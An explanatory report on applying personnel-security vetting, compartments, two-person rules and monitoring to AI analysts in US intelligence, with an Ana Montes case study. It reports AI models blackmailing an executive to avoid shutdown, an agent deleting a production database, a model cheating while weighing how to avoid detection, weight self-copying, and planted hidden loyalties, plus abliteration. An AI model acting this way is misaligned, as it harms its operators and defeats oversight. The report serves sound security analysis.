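# Applying personnel security to AI intelligence analysts: vetting, re-checking, compartments, two-person rules and monitoring

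## What personnel security does and what an AI analyst is

Personnel security is the set of measures an organisation uses to ensure that people with access to valuable things are trustworthy and remain so. Intelligence agencies depend on it more than most employers because an analyst needs secrets to do the job and could steal them. Locks and encryption keep strangers away but do little against an insider, meaning a person or system that uses authorised access in ways that harm the organisation, deliberately or not.

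Agencies in the United States now also give classified material to AI systems, mainly large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write, summarise and answer questions. Someone has to decide whether a given system may have that access. Security officers' practices are an obvious place to start, because officers use them to make a similar decision about people they don't know. A small body of research has begun to examine which of these practices carry over to AI.

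### The five layers

A new analyst at a US agency meets five layers of personnel security, roughly in this order:

- Adjudication comes before any classified work: officials read a file of evidence about the applicant and decide whether he or she is eligible for access to classified information.
- Continuous evaluation, which US practice now also calls continuous vetting, repeats the checks for as long as the person holds the clearance.
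- Need-to-know is the rule that a clearance alone gives no access, because the holder must also require the particular information for an assigned task. The strictest form is the compartment, a body of classified information open only to people whom the agency has specifically admitted to it.
- The two-person rule reserves a sensitive act for two authorised and competent people together, so that neither can do it alone.
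- User activity monitoring is the agency's recording and review of what account holders do on classified networks.

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, sort protective measures by when they act. Paul Martin once headed the British government's protective security centre, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. Pre-trust measures, which include adjudication, come before the decision to trust someone. In-trust measures, which include continuous evaluation and monitoring, come after the person has access. Martin and Mercer do not place need-to-know or the two-person rule in either group, but these fit best among the in-trust measures because they constrain people who already have access. All of these measures rest on what Martin and Mercer call foundations, such as governance and culture, which determine whether a colleague who notices something odd will report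 it and whether anyone has the authority to act on the report.

So four of the five layers apply after the agency has approved someone, which fits the case histories. According to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders turned after joining, and deliberate infiltration is less common.

### What AI analysts do today

An AI analyst is an AI system that selects, summarises or judges intelligence reporting, with access to classified material and some discretion. The discretion separates it from a search engine, which returns every cable containing a given name and leaves the reader to choose among them. A model that turns four hundred cables into one page has already made most of those choices. *AI and expertise*, an essay on the CIA's website by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name William Martin, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers hand their senses and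 their sense-making to a service that can look where they cannot. An agency that has a model summarise its reporting delegates part of that work again, this time to the model.

Public information about AI in intelligence analysis comes mostly from officials who favour it. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave the fullest account on 9 April 2026. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he said the agency would put AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software in the coming years. They would help draft key judgments (the headline conclusions of an assessment), edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards and flag trends for people to review. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he said. But he expected that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents, models that take a series of actions through software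 tools with little supervision.

Ellis also said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further than Defense One by describing the report as written without humans, which matters when judging how much discretion the system had. Neither account identifies who chose the subject or checked the text.

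The plans have progressed since April. On 8 September Ellis said that the CIA was already giving officers advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*. The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, had promised in June to take "smart risks" with the technology, but insisted that only people can decide which path to follow (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026). *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) are all changing to adopt AI faster.

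AI models already run on classified networks. ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* lists ChatDIA, a language model that the DIA has put on a top-secret network, and Osiris, a CIA platform that summarises openly available material for all 18 US intelligence agencies. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a June policy memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, reports that the Pentagon also runs models at Impact Levels 6 and 7, two of its labels for classified network environments. The Pentagon's general platform, GenAI.mil, has passed 1.3 million users, and staff may build agents there that work on the department's most sensitive unclassified data. On 7 October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot programme in which AI will help manage classification (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that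 will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Such a system could influence what gets classified as well as read classified information.

None of these products is a single analyst like an officer. One model can run as thousands of instances for as many officers, and each instance is a running copy of the model with its own task and working context. Every instance also has a training lineage, which consists of the base model, training data and later training that produced its model. Copies and closely related models share a lineage, so two products with different names may have the same flaw. Ellis wants several suppliers so that no single company can constrain the CIA, but models from different suppliers may still share a lineage.

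### Error, misuse and misalignment

Most failures of an AI analyst have nothing to do with loyalty. In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, Graves (2026) classes a model that invents an answer as an accuracy problem, one that fails a benchmark as a performance problem, and a software flaw that lets an attacker in as a cybersecurity problem. Her counterintelligence question is narrower. It applies to a system that has trusted access, some delegated discretion and enough influence to shape what the institution believes, but whose process is hard to inspect.

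If an AI analyst reports that a brigade moved on Tuesday when the cable gives Thursday, it has made an error but has not misused its access. If it uses a detail from a compartmented cable, which it read for one task, to improve a brief for readers outside the compartment, it has made an unauthorised disclosure, even if every word of the brief is true. An accuracy test would not detect that disclosure.

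Omission is harder to classify. One summary that leaves out an important report looks like an error, but the same kind of omission across a hundred summaries looks like something more, even if nobody planned it. Graves uses two historical cases to explain why this belongs with insider problems. Kim Philby, the senior MI6 officer who spied for the Soviet Union, rose to run the section that worked against Soviet intelligence, which put him where information was turned into judgments. In 1973, Israeli intelligence was misled by a trusted assumption rather than a traitor. Its analysts had warnings of the coming attack but discounted them because they assumed that Egypt would not attack before it had air superiority. An AI analyst that ranks and trims reporting can lead everyone who reads its output to share such an assumption.

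AI researchers call one possible cause misalignment. Pistillo and colleagues define it as a situation in which a model's goals, and therefore its behaviour, deviate from what its developers or deployers intended. The definition of an insider threat depends on access and harm. It does not require greed or resentment, though the word "goals" suggests them. *Defining Insider Threats*, a reference page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes malicious, complacent and unintentional acts, and covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly".

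A commercial incident from May 2026 shows how little motive an AI agent needs to cause harm. An agent at PocketOS, a software company, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database along with its backups. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that the company's chief executive blamed a blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. The agent had legitimate access and did great harm with it, which a security officer can see without knowing what the agent "wanted".

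The best-known laboratory case looks more sinister. In June 2025 researchers at the AI developer Anthropic gave its model Claude control of a fictional company's email account. The messages revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and that he was having an affair, and the model wrote to him threatening to expose it. In similar tests of 16 models from several developers, most resorted to blackmail at least some of the time. According to Graves, Anthropic later attributed the behaviour to training text full of stories about machines resisting shutdown, which the model drew on when it met a similar scenario. If that is correct, the behaviour didn't come from anything like a grudge, though the executive would have received the same threat either way.

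### Three proposals for joining the two fields

Three recent works try to connect personnel security with AI, and they ask for different things.

Martin and Mercer compare AI systems to human insiders, but repeatedly caution readers about the analogy. They define a human insider as a person who abuses an organisation's trust in a way that could harm it, and suggest that replacing "person" with "entity" makes the definition cover AI as well. They concede that the usual checks made before trusting a person do not map directly onto a model, though some have rough counterparts. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, resembles a CV. The country where a developer built the model might stand in for nationality, and dirty training data for keeping bad company. A register of wrongdoing by AI systems, if a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute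 kept one, would be something like a criminal record. Once a model is at work, models from other vendors could check its output, much as colleagues notice each other's odd behaviour.

Of the four qualities by which people judge a person's trustworthiness, they think integrity, competence and consistency translate reasonably well to AI, but benign intentions translate badly. They also admit that personnel security is an immature discipline and that many of its practices are supported by limited evidence. Some measures copied from people to models have therefore not been shown to work even on people.

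Pistillo and colleagues make the much stronger claim that the insider risk from an AI model is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that staff pose, because models now have privileged access and a growing ability to act against the organisation's wishes. They match behaviours from laboratory tests to categories in insider-threat manuals. Covert whistleblowing corresponds to a leak, tampering with a task to sabotage, and a model's attempt to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to theft. They propose adapting the existing government programmes, with adversarial tests in realistic settings, continuous monitoring, and control measures for models that get past both. They also want written grounds for disqualifying a model and clear procedures for revoking its access.

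Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, proposes an AI counterintelligence officer who would work inside the agency, separate from the vendor, with a clearance and enough technical knowledge to understand model auditors' findings. The officer would ask which agents accessed which datasets, which products they helped to shape, and whether they behaved differently in high-stakes work than in routine work. Graves thinks the vendor cannot do this job because it can patch a model but cannot recall an intelligence estimate.

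The proposals also differ on how much of a mind to attribute to the model. Martin and Mercer wrote in 2025 that misleading output from a language model does not show an intent to deceive. Graves cites later work by Anthropic on translating a model's internal activity into plain language. In one case, a model cheated on a training task while the translation suggested it was considering how to avoid detection. She treats that as evidence about monitoring rather than proof of a human-like motive, which seems the safer reading.

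### How far the equivalence holds

The Apollo memo's claim is weaker than it sounds, because Pistillo and colleagues reduce insider risk to two elements, authorised access and damaging action, and make intent optional. By that definition, a badly written backup script with administrator rights is also functionally indistinguishable from a saboteur. The argument usefully establishes that a model can cause the same kinds of damage as an employee, but it does not show that the damage is as likely, that it has the same causes, or that the same measures would catch it.

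There is little evidence about how likely an AI analyst is to behave badly. Much of it comes from scenarios that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such findings do not necessarily predict behaviour after deployment. They mention occasional anomalies outside the laboratory, but these cannot be used to estimate a rate for classified work. Good test results do not show that bad behaviour is unlikely, either. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a later Claude model's blackmail rate was near zero, but Graves warns against taking comfort from that, because a model in an intelligence workflow would probably go wrong in a less dramatic way.

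The causes and remedies differ more clearly between models and people. Graves notes that models do not betray anyone for money, ideology, coercion or ego, so vetting them for debts or grievances would find nothing. It is also not obvious that punishment would deter a model, and Martin and Mercer aim their version of deterrence at the outsiders who might plant or manipulate one. Some of the differences help the agency, which can pause a model, copy it, test it thousands of times and study its internals, none of which it can do to an officer. Others increase the risk, because a model typically has access to far more material than one employee, and there is no science of its behaviour comparable to a century of psychology.

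The government's record with human insiders is also less reassuring than the memo implies. The memo recommends that the government address AI insiders "as it has successfully done" with human ones. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow from inside the FBI for more than two decades. According to Graves, the FBI caught him through evidence from a Russian source after routine monitoring had failed. The memo's own list of cases includes Ana Montes, the DIA analyst who spied for Cuba.

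The equivalence between an AI analyst and a human one is sound for consequences but doubtful for almost everything else. Information leaked from a compartment does the same harm whoever leaked it, so an agency has good reason to give a model no more access than it would give an unproven person in the same job. It has much less reason to assume that the warning signs of a disloyal officer will appear in a model.

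One response is to rely less on finding out whether the model is trustworthy. An AI control protocol is a set of safeguards meant to limit the harm a model can do even if it is untrustworthy. This makes it more like compartments, the two-person rule and monitoring than like adjudication, which is meant to establish trust.

### The gap in US rules

US insider-threat programmes were developed when every insider was human, and the rules are worded accordingly. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, the web version of the memo, names the main texts: section 951 of the 2017 defence authorisation act and the Pentagon's Instruction 5205.16, which refer to "a person", and the operating manual for cleared contractors, which defines an insider as "personnel". Most such frameworks, though not all, use similar wording. An agency can still monitor a model under its ordinary computer-security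 rules, but it has no clear duty to run an insider-threat programme that covers the model.

Congress had already touched on the subject in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. Section 1513 orders a security framework for AI that covers insider threats, data poisoning and tampering, and includes continuous monitoring and incident reporting, according to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025). The threats it lists read as dangers to AI systems. Section 6602 is closer to vetting because it tells the heads of intelligence agencies to track the "lawfulness, and trustworthiness" of their AI, among other qualities, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The good bad and really weird AI provisions*. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) that the section gives little guidance on how to do this.

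The main directive since then is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026). It requires AI in national security work to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. It also keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. These duties overlap with those of an insider-threat programme, but the memorandum never treats an AI system as an insider. It mentions personnel vetting once, as help the government may offer AI companies.

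Other texts from 2026 leave the same space empty:

- A House amendment that the House Rules Committee received in June would order guidance on insider threats at AI contractors, where the insiders are the contractors' people.
- The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that reached the Senate calendar in May, has eleven sections on AI, and none of their headings mentions insider risk.
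- CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September for the first time since 2020. The new AI material covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive employees and leaves out AI agents as a source of risk, as SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) notes.
- Guidance from the NSA and allied agencies recommends that organisations introduce AI agents incrementally, with rigorous monitoring and human oversight. It is advice, and it creates no insider-threat duty.

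None of these closes the gap that the memo describes. A change is most likely to come in the documents that NSPM-11 ordered: a governance policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex within 90 days, then a joint risk strategy and standard testing methods within 120 days, which fell around the start of October. An official approving a system should ask for these documents first, since at least the annex will not be public. There is a practical need for the change. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access in the age* cites a Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency bulletin reporting that 44% of the organisations surveyed had minimal or no visibility into what their AI agents were doing.

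## How each layer handled Ana Montes

Ana Montes spied for Cuba throughout her 16 years as an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency. She did much the same work as an AI analyst and passed through nearly every layer of personnel security. The fullest public account of how those layers performed is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), released with heavy redactions. The Inspector General's team reviewed more than 250,000 pages, interviewed 78 current and former government employees, and read more than 40 transcripts of Montes's debriefings after her arrest.

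Much of the evidence about her methods therefore comes from Montes herself. Her plea agreement required her to tell the truth, but she is an imperfect witness. She insisted that the Cubans had no part in her decision to apply to the DIA, although her lawyer had told prosecutors that the Cubans steered her there and helped with the application.

Cuban intelligence recruited Montes in December 1984 through a fellow graduate student, when she was a paralegal at the Justice Department. She joined the DIA nine months later, and the FBI told CNN (2016) that she was a fully recruited spy by then. She only partly fits the usual pattern, in which insiders turn after joining, because she turned after entering government but before joining the DIA.

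The dates below come from the Inspector General's review, except the polygraph date, which is redacted in the released text. *Ignoring Science After Cuban Spy Ana Belen Montes Beat the Polygraph*, an article on a website that campaigns against polygraph testing, quotes the DIA investigator Scott Carmichael, who dates the test to March 1994. This is consistent with the review, which places the test in the part of her career that ended in 1994.

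| Date | Layer | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1980 | Adjudication | The FBI investigates her for a Justice Department job; sources call her loyal | Eligible for top-secret and compartmented material |
| February 1986 | Adjudication | The DIA, short of analysts, grants a waiver before her new investigation is complete | Access to compartmented material |
| June–July 1986 | Adjudication | The completed investigation raises doubts about her degree and her trustworthiness | Eligibility confirmed |
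| 1986–1988 | Monitoring | Supervisors certify each year that they know of no security problem | No action |
| September–October 1991 | Continuous evaluation | She admits a false statement on her 1985 application, and adjudicators note it | Eligibility renewed |
| March 1992 | Continuous evaluation | She asks for her own security file | The DIA releases it; she passes the investigative reports to Cuba |
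| March 1994 | Continuous evaluation | She takes a polygraph test | Pass |
| April–November 1996 | Monitoring | A co-worker reports her, and a DIA agent interviews her | The agent cannot substantiate the report |
| September 1996–March 1997 | Continuous evaluation | Investigators and adjudicators carry out a second reinvestigation | No concerns |
| February 1997–February 2000 | Need-to-know | Officials admit her to further restricted programmes | Wider access |
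| September–October 2000 | None of the five | DIA investigators match her to the FBI's description of an unknown Cuban agent | The FBI takes up the case |
| September 2001 | None of the five | The FBI arrests her | Guilty plea and a 25-year sentence in 2002 |

### Adjudication and re-checking

The 1980 decision may well have been correct, since Montes did not meet Cuban intelligence until more than four years later. The problem arose in February 1986, when DIA security officials relied on the 1980 investigation, an interview and partial records checks to justify the waiver. Together these exceeded the official requirements, but the old investigation could not reveal that Montes had since gone to graduate school, become outraged by US support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, agreed to help Cuba and made a secret trip there.

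By the time the new investigation was complete, Montes had been reading compartmented material for about four months. The investigators had found that she claimed a master's degree that Johns Hopkins had not yet awarded, and they raised other doubts about her trustworthiness. Because she was still on probation, the case went to the personnel office for possible dismissal. According to the Inspector General, officials failed to agree on whether the problem was one of security or personnel. They exchanged informal notes, took no formal action and certified her.

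A Justice Department official had also suggested that she was disloyal because she opposed US policy on Nicaragua. When an investigator raised her loyalty in June 1986, she answered that a citizen was entitled to criticise the government. She was right, and an adjudicator could hardly have rejected her for such criticism. But she later said the interview had made her realise she must be more careful about voicing these opinions, which were the most visible sign of her motive.

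In the 1991 reinvestigation, five colleagues and supervisors spoke well of her. She admitted that on her application she had given a false date for what appears to have been drug use, though the word is redacted in the released text. The adjudicators wrote that she tended to "twist the truth" and that her honesty was still some cause for concern. They renewed her access anyway, partly because the deception was six years old. In 1986, when it was more recent, two offices had each left the doubts about her honesty for the other to handle.

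Five months later she asked for her security file under the Privacy Act, a law she knew well from handling information requests at the Justice Department. The DIA gave her all the investigative material, and she photographed the reports for the Cubans. She said the Cubans cared less about what the reports contained than that an employee could get them. Even so, such reports would help a foreign intelligence service learn what investigators ask and which answers they accept.

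When suspicion finally fell on Montes, nobody could re-examine her polygraph charts. The Inspector General notes that the DIA kept the written result in an employee's security file but kept the charts for only 90 days. He recommended that the Pentagon keep charts for 35 years and that the DIA test every applicant for a post with top-secret access. The campaigners object that he recommended more of a test that had just failed, though her pass alone cannot establish how accurate the test is.

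The second reinvestigation overlapped with the DIA's inquiry into the co-worker's report. Neither the investigators nor the adjudicators noted any area of concern.

### Need-to-know

The need-to-know rule seems to have protected the Justice Department's files. Montes could see documents only when her duties required it, and most of what she saw was narrow and historical. She concluded that she would have to work elsewhere to be useful to Nicaragua, so the rule also gave her a reason to move to an agency with far more valuable files.

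At the DIA she was careful to obey the rule. She searched classified systems only for topics she could explain as part of her job. Guards inspected bags at random, so she decided never to carry classified papers out of the building. Instead, she memorised what she read and reconstructed it later for her handlers. The Inspector General's team found no evidence that she ever smuggled out a document. She also told the Cubans that she would not seek information outside her area, and they accepted this.

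Her restraint kept less from Cuba than it might seem, because in February 1993 the DIA put her to work on Cuba full time. An analyst who covers a country legitimately needs much of the information that country's spies most want. Michelle Van Cleave, a former head of US counterintelligence, told Congress in 2012 that Montes had compromised every collection programme focused on Cuba, according to the Center for a Free Cuba.

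Officials also controlled her access to compartments loosely. They admitted her to a new sub-compartment in February 1997, around the time adjudicators were finishing her second reinvestigation, and to further programmes in May 1997, January 1999 and February 2000. When one office tried to end her access to a programme, it asked her to come in and sign the forms, but she never did. The Pentagon had no central register of who belonged to its special access programmes, which are among its most tightly restricted. In 2005, almost four years after her arrest, the Inspector General still warned that his list of her accesses might be incomplete.

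He mentions no two-person rule in her work, and it is hard to see where one would have applied, because she didn't need a colleague's approval to remember what she read.

### Monitoring by colleagues and by machine

Defence regulations required an annual certificate from Montes's supervisor and listed the warning signs to look for: drinking, debts, trouble with the police, emotional problems, foreign contacts and drugs. Montes showed her supervisors none of these. She lived modestly and said she would have refused Cuban money, and the Inspector General found no credible evidence of large payments. One senior supervisor knew that her politics leaned left but never questioned her loyalty. Another approved of her attending outside meetings on Cuba, believing that analysts improved by hearing several points of view. Her supervisors also had good reason to be pleased with her work, since DIA managers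 gave her the difficult jobs.

Only one DIA employee, a co-worker, is on record as reporting a concern about Montes. On 23 February 1996, at a meeting she had arranged, US officials debriefed representatives of a think tank who had visited Cuba. The next day, Cuban fighters shot down two light aircraft flown by Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group. About a day later, someone from the think tank told the press that the US government shared the blame. The co-worker suspected that Cuban intelligence had orchestrated the sequence to sway American opinion and that Montes had helped. He had also heard that, while working on the crisis at the Pentagon, she took a phone call, became agitated and left early.

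He reported this in April, but the DIA did not interview her until 13 November. At first she thought the interview was part of her routine reinvestigation. According to the Inspector General, she relaxed once she realised the questions were about the shootdown, and she answered them all satisfactorily. Other officials confirmed her account of the meeting, and the agent closed the matter.

The co-worker was right to suspect Montes, but he based his suspicion on one episode in which nobody could prove she had done wrong. The agent questioned her about that episode, and her answers held up. A broader question, such as whether her contacts and travel made sense taken together, would have been more dangerous for her, but the agent had little basis for asking it.

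The DIA told staff that it might monitor their computers at any time, and Montes assumed that it always did. The Inspector General suggests that this may have deterred her from downloading classified files. If so, monitoring changed her method and probably reduced how much she passed, but it did not stop her from spying. From 1986 to late 1998 she met her handlers every two or three weeks, usually at weekends in restaurants near Metro stations. If she kept to that schedule, she attended more than 200 meetings, all in places where no workplace system could monitor her.

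### How investigators identified her

Redactions cover most of this part of the record. The least redacted account is in the DIA's comments on the draft review, which are not neutral because the agency was defending its investigators.

By 1998 the FBI was looking for a Cuban agent in the US government and had a profile but no name. Investigators at first thought the person most likely worked at the CIA. One important clue was a trip to the US naval base at Guantanamo, but the military command that held the flight records destroyed them after six months, and the search led nowhere. Another clue was a reference to "safe", which the FBI could not interpret. SAFE was the name of a classified message system that DIA analysts used.

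In September 2000 DIA investigators began to focus seriously on Montes. According to the DIA, they identified her on the same day they learned the basic facts of the FBI's search. They knew that she had access to SAFE, and her travel vouchers confirmed a trip, presumably the one to Guantanamo, though the destination is redacted in the released text. The FBI at first rejected her as a suspect and accepted her as one only after several contentious meetings. From 13 October the two agencies worked together closely.

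Agents then followed her by car and on foot, according to Stars and Stripes (2022), and filmed her using pay phones although she had a mobile phone in her purse. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the DIA assigned her to a team that would support operations in Afghanistan, and the DIA's director wanted the matter settled before the bombing began. The FBI arrested her on 21 September. The Washington Times (2003) reported that she was under suspicion in 1994 and discovered in late 1999, but neither date fits the Inspector General's chronology.

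The source of the original clues is unclear. At her arrest, FBI agents told Montes that they had information from a senior Cuban intelligence official, which may have been true or may have been a way to make her talk. Either way, investigators began with evidence of a spy and had to work out who it was, whereas vetting looks for evidence about a known person. A Pentagon counterintelligence official told the review team that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky."

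Investigators still needed ordinary information, the vouchers and the knowledge of who used SAFE, to confirm the match. Secrecy among the investigators probably delayed her detection by years. The Inspector General found at least 11 cases in which indifferent management held up the sharing of counterespionage information, and concluded that this reluctance to share let Montes continue spying for a number of years. If the DIA's same-day claim is correct, the people who could recognise her had simply not seen the description. Peter Lapp, one of the FBI agents on the case, is more cautious. He says in Spyscape's *The Queen of Cuba, Part 1* that in a perfect world she should have been detected far earlier, but leaves open whether she could have been.

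### Whether she slanted her analysis

The public record does not settle whether Montes slanted her analysis. She said she tried hard never to write anything she could not support with available intelligence. She had a practical reason to be careful, because biased work could have cost her the reputation that gave her access. Her superiors praised her papers. Some analysts and managers outside the Defense Department thought less of her and found her unyielding on Latin America, but that alone does not show that her work was biased.

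Others believed that she had shaped the official view. The Washington Times reported in 2003 that her reports were being checked for disinformation as part of the damage assessment, and that unnamed officials considered the DIA's analysis of Cuba biased. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, publicly blamed her for what he saw as too mild a view of the Cuban threat. The blog Mambi Watch (2008) replied that US threat assessments of Cuba had not changed since 1998, despite her exposure. If she had distorted them, one might expect her former colleagues to have corrected them afterwards. This is only weak evidence that she did not, because her colleagues could have kept relying on assumptions she had introduced.

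The DIA raised another possibility in its comments on the review, complaining that the draft left out Cuban deception. Its investigators believed this deception had effectively supported Cuba's agent operations, but the released text does not explain how. Cuba could have used what Montes revealed about US collection to plant false signals for the US to collect, which would have misled honest analysts without Montes having to write anything false.

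Her rule of writing only what the evidence supported would not have prevented omissions either. If she had left out an inconvenient report, a reviewer who checked each claim against its source would still have passed the paper. To find the omission, the reviewer would have had to look at what she had read and decided not to use.

### What one case can show

Montes followed the rules that others could check. She took no papers home, made no searches she could not explain and earned excellent appraisals. Both a spy and a loyal analyst can behave this way, so such behaviour is weak evidence of loyalty.

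A clean conduct record is weak evidence of loyalty, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 95 of every 100 loyal analysts would have a clean record, and that 80 of every 100 careful spies would too. If the chance that a particular analyst is a spy starts at 1 in 1,000, a clean record lowers it only to about 1 in 1,190. The same reasoning applies to an AI analyst that has behaved well under rules it knows. Good behaviour is stronger evidence when a disloyal system would have found it hard to behave the same way.

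Her file contained warnings, and in hindsight the doubts of 1986, 1991 and 1996 look like a pattern. But the Inspector General does not say how many loyal employees had similar entries, so nobody can tell how many of them a stricter standard would have excluded.

The case also cannot show how many spies the same layers deterred or rejected. The Naval Investigative Service turned Montes down in 1985, for reasons the review does not give. According to the Inspector General, four other American spies would not have applied for jobs that required a counterintelligence polygraph, because they feared it would expose them. Montes knew that the DIA, unlike the CIA and NSA, did not polygraph applicants. Carmichael told The Washington Times (2007) that he suspected a whole cadre of undetected Cuban agents in Washington, but he offered only the suspicion. Calculating a success rate for the layers would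 require counts of the people they deterred and the spies they missed, and neither count exists.

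## Adjudicating a model before it gets access

US agencies use Security Executive Agent Directive 4 to decide who may see classified information. The Director of National Intelligence signed it in December 2016, and it took effect in June 2017. The Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) reprints it. The directive applies to a "covered individual", defined as a person, so no official has a duty to adjudicate a language model under it. Pistillo and colleagues nonetheless list its guidelines among the measures that the government should adapt to AI. An agency that tries this must decide exactly what it is clearing and who should gather the evidence, two questions that rarely cause trouble with people.

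### How adjudicators decide about a person

Investigators first check the applicant's employment and finances, conduct an interview and compile a file. A trained adjudicator then assesses the file against 13 guidelines, lettered A to M, on matters such as allegiance, debt and drug use. Each guideline describes a concern, then lists conditions that may disqualify the applicant and conditions that may mitigate the concern. For example, unpaid debts may disqualify someone, but they count for less if a medical emergency caused them and the person acted responsibly afterwards.

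Adjudicators make a common-sense judgment of the whole person rather than adding up a score. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *The Adjudicative Process* lists nine factors that guide this judgment, including how serious and how recent the conduct was, the person's age at the time, the motive, the potential for coercion and the likelihood that it will happen again. One serious fact or a pattern of minor ones can be enough for a refusal.

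Access must be "clearly consistent" with the interests of the United States, and adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Adjudicators still have to use judgment when they apply a strict rule. In 1991, under earlier rules, adjudicators recertified Ana Montes even though they had written down their doubts about her honesty.

The directive also allows four exceptions for people who do not meet the full standard. An agency may grant a waiver when the benefit of access clearly outweighs the security concern. It may also approve someone on condition of extra monitoring or restricted access. A "deviation" covers a significant gap in the investigation, such as a missing interview, and a fourth category covers overdue reinvestigations. Deviations will matter most for AI, because few agencies will ever have a complete file on a model.

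AI is already used in vetting people for clearances. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official at the clearance agency who says it is trying to use AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. An agency could therefore use one model's judgments to help decide which people to trust while it is still deciding whether to trust another model.

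### What the clearance attaches to

A human clearance applies to a person, whom colleagues can recognise from one day to the next. For a model, an agency could clear a name, a set of weights or a full configuration, meaning one exact combination of weights, instructions, tools, memory and data access.

Clearing a model by name is like clearing a job title and letting the employer decide who fills the post. It is the easiest option but the worst, because a supplier can put new weights behind the same name in a routine update, and users may not notice.

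Clearing the weights fixes this, because an agency can compute a hash of the weight file, a short string that changes if anything in the file changes. The clearance should then lapse whenever anyone trains the model further, because even slight training can add a hidden loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) added a small trained component to an existing model. Its answers in ordinary conversation barely changed, but it encouraged extreme acts on behalf of one politician in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger this. The rule has to apply to the agency too. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report that developers have already used Pentagon data for fine-tuning, which is further training on specialised material.

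A hash shows that a file is the one somebody approved, but not where it came from. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) tests a way to detect "abliteration", an edit to the weights that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. The auditor compares the suspect model with a trusted original. The method still works if the auditor mistakenly picks a close relative of the original. It fails if the supposed original is itself corrupt, and both of the tampered models that the researchers tested this way passed. They conclude that trust has to start from a hash signed by the publisher or a lineage recorded by secure hardware, never from a base model nominated by whoever uploaded the file. For an agency, a provenance check would mean following such signatures from the base model through every later round of training. Even an unbroken chain of signatures only shows who did the training,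 not whether they did it honestly.

Vetting only a model's weights also leaves out everything around them, such as its instructions and tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained some models on documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. This was enough to make the models behave as the documents described when their instructions identified them as PRISM-4. An agency that tested the same weights under another identity might see nothing unusual. A model that can only return a summary to one officer also has fewer ways to do harm than the same weights with an email account.

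Clearing the configuration covers all of this, but changing even one line of the instructions creates a new configuration to clear, and a memory that grows with use changes the configuration every day. Incoming material also remains unchecked, because nobody can list in advance the documents an AI analyst will read.

The human system separates general eligibility from admission to a particular compartment, and the same division could work for models. An agency could audit each set of weights and its lineage once, in depth, and then run a shorter set of tests on each configuration before granting access to that configuration alone. It would need to reset the model's memory at intervals or repeat the tests when the memory changed substantially. The central record, which the directive already requires for people, would have to hold the hash, the instructions and the list of tools. Otherwise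 a second agency that accepted the first one's decision could not check that it had the same configuration. Most of the money should go to auditing the weights, because a flaw planted there reaches every copy.

### The thirteen guidelines applied to a model

Some guidelines translate into tests that an agency could run on a model now. For others, only a small part of the original reasoning still applies, and a few have no counterpart. The ratings below are judgments about how well each guideline applies to a model, and a counterpart rated "working" may still be a weak test.

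| Guideline | Concern about a person | Nearest check on a model | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance | Support for espionage, sabotage or terrorism | Provenance records and audits for hidden loyalties | Working |
| B. Foreign influence | Foreign ties that someone could exploit | Origin of the base model, data and later training, and who can still change them | Working |
| C. Foreign preference | Acts that favour another country | Matched questions that differ only in the country | Working |
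| D. Sexual behaviour | Poor judgment or exposure to coercion | No check | None |
| E. Personal conduct | Dishonesty, above all towards investigators | Honesty under test | Working |
| F. Finances | Debts or unexplained wealth | Susceptibility to outside manipulation | Remote |
| G. Alcohol | Impaired judgment and self-control | No check | None |
| H. Drugs | Impairment and disregard for the law | No check | None |
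| I. Psychological conditions | Impaired judgment or reliability | Erratic output on long or unusual tasks | Remote |
| J. Criminal conduct | Unwillingness to obey the law | Incident records for the model and its relatives | Remote |
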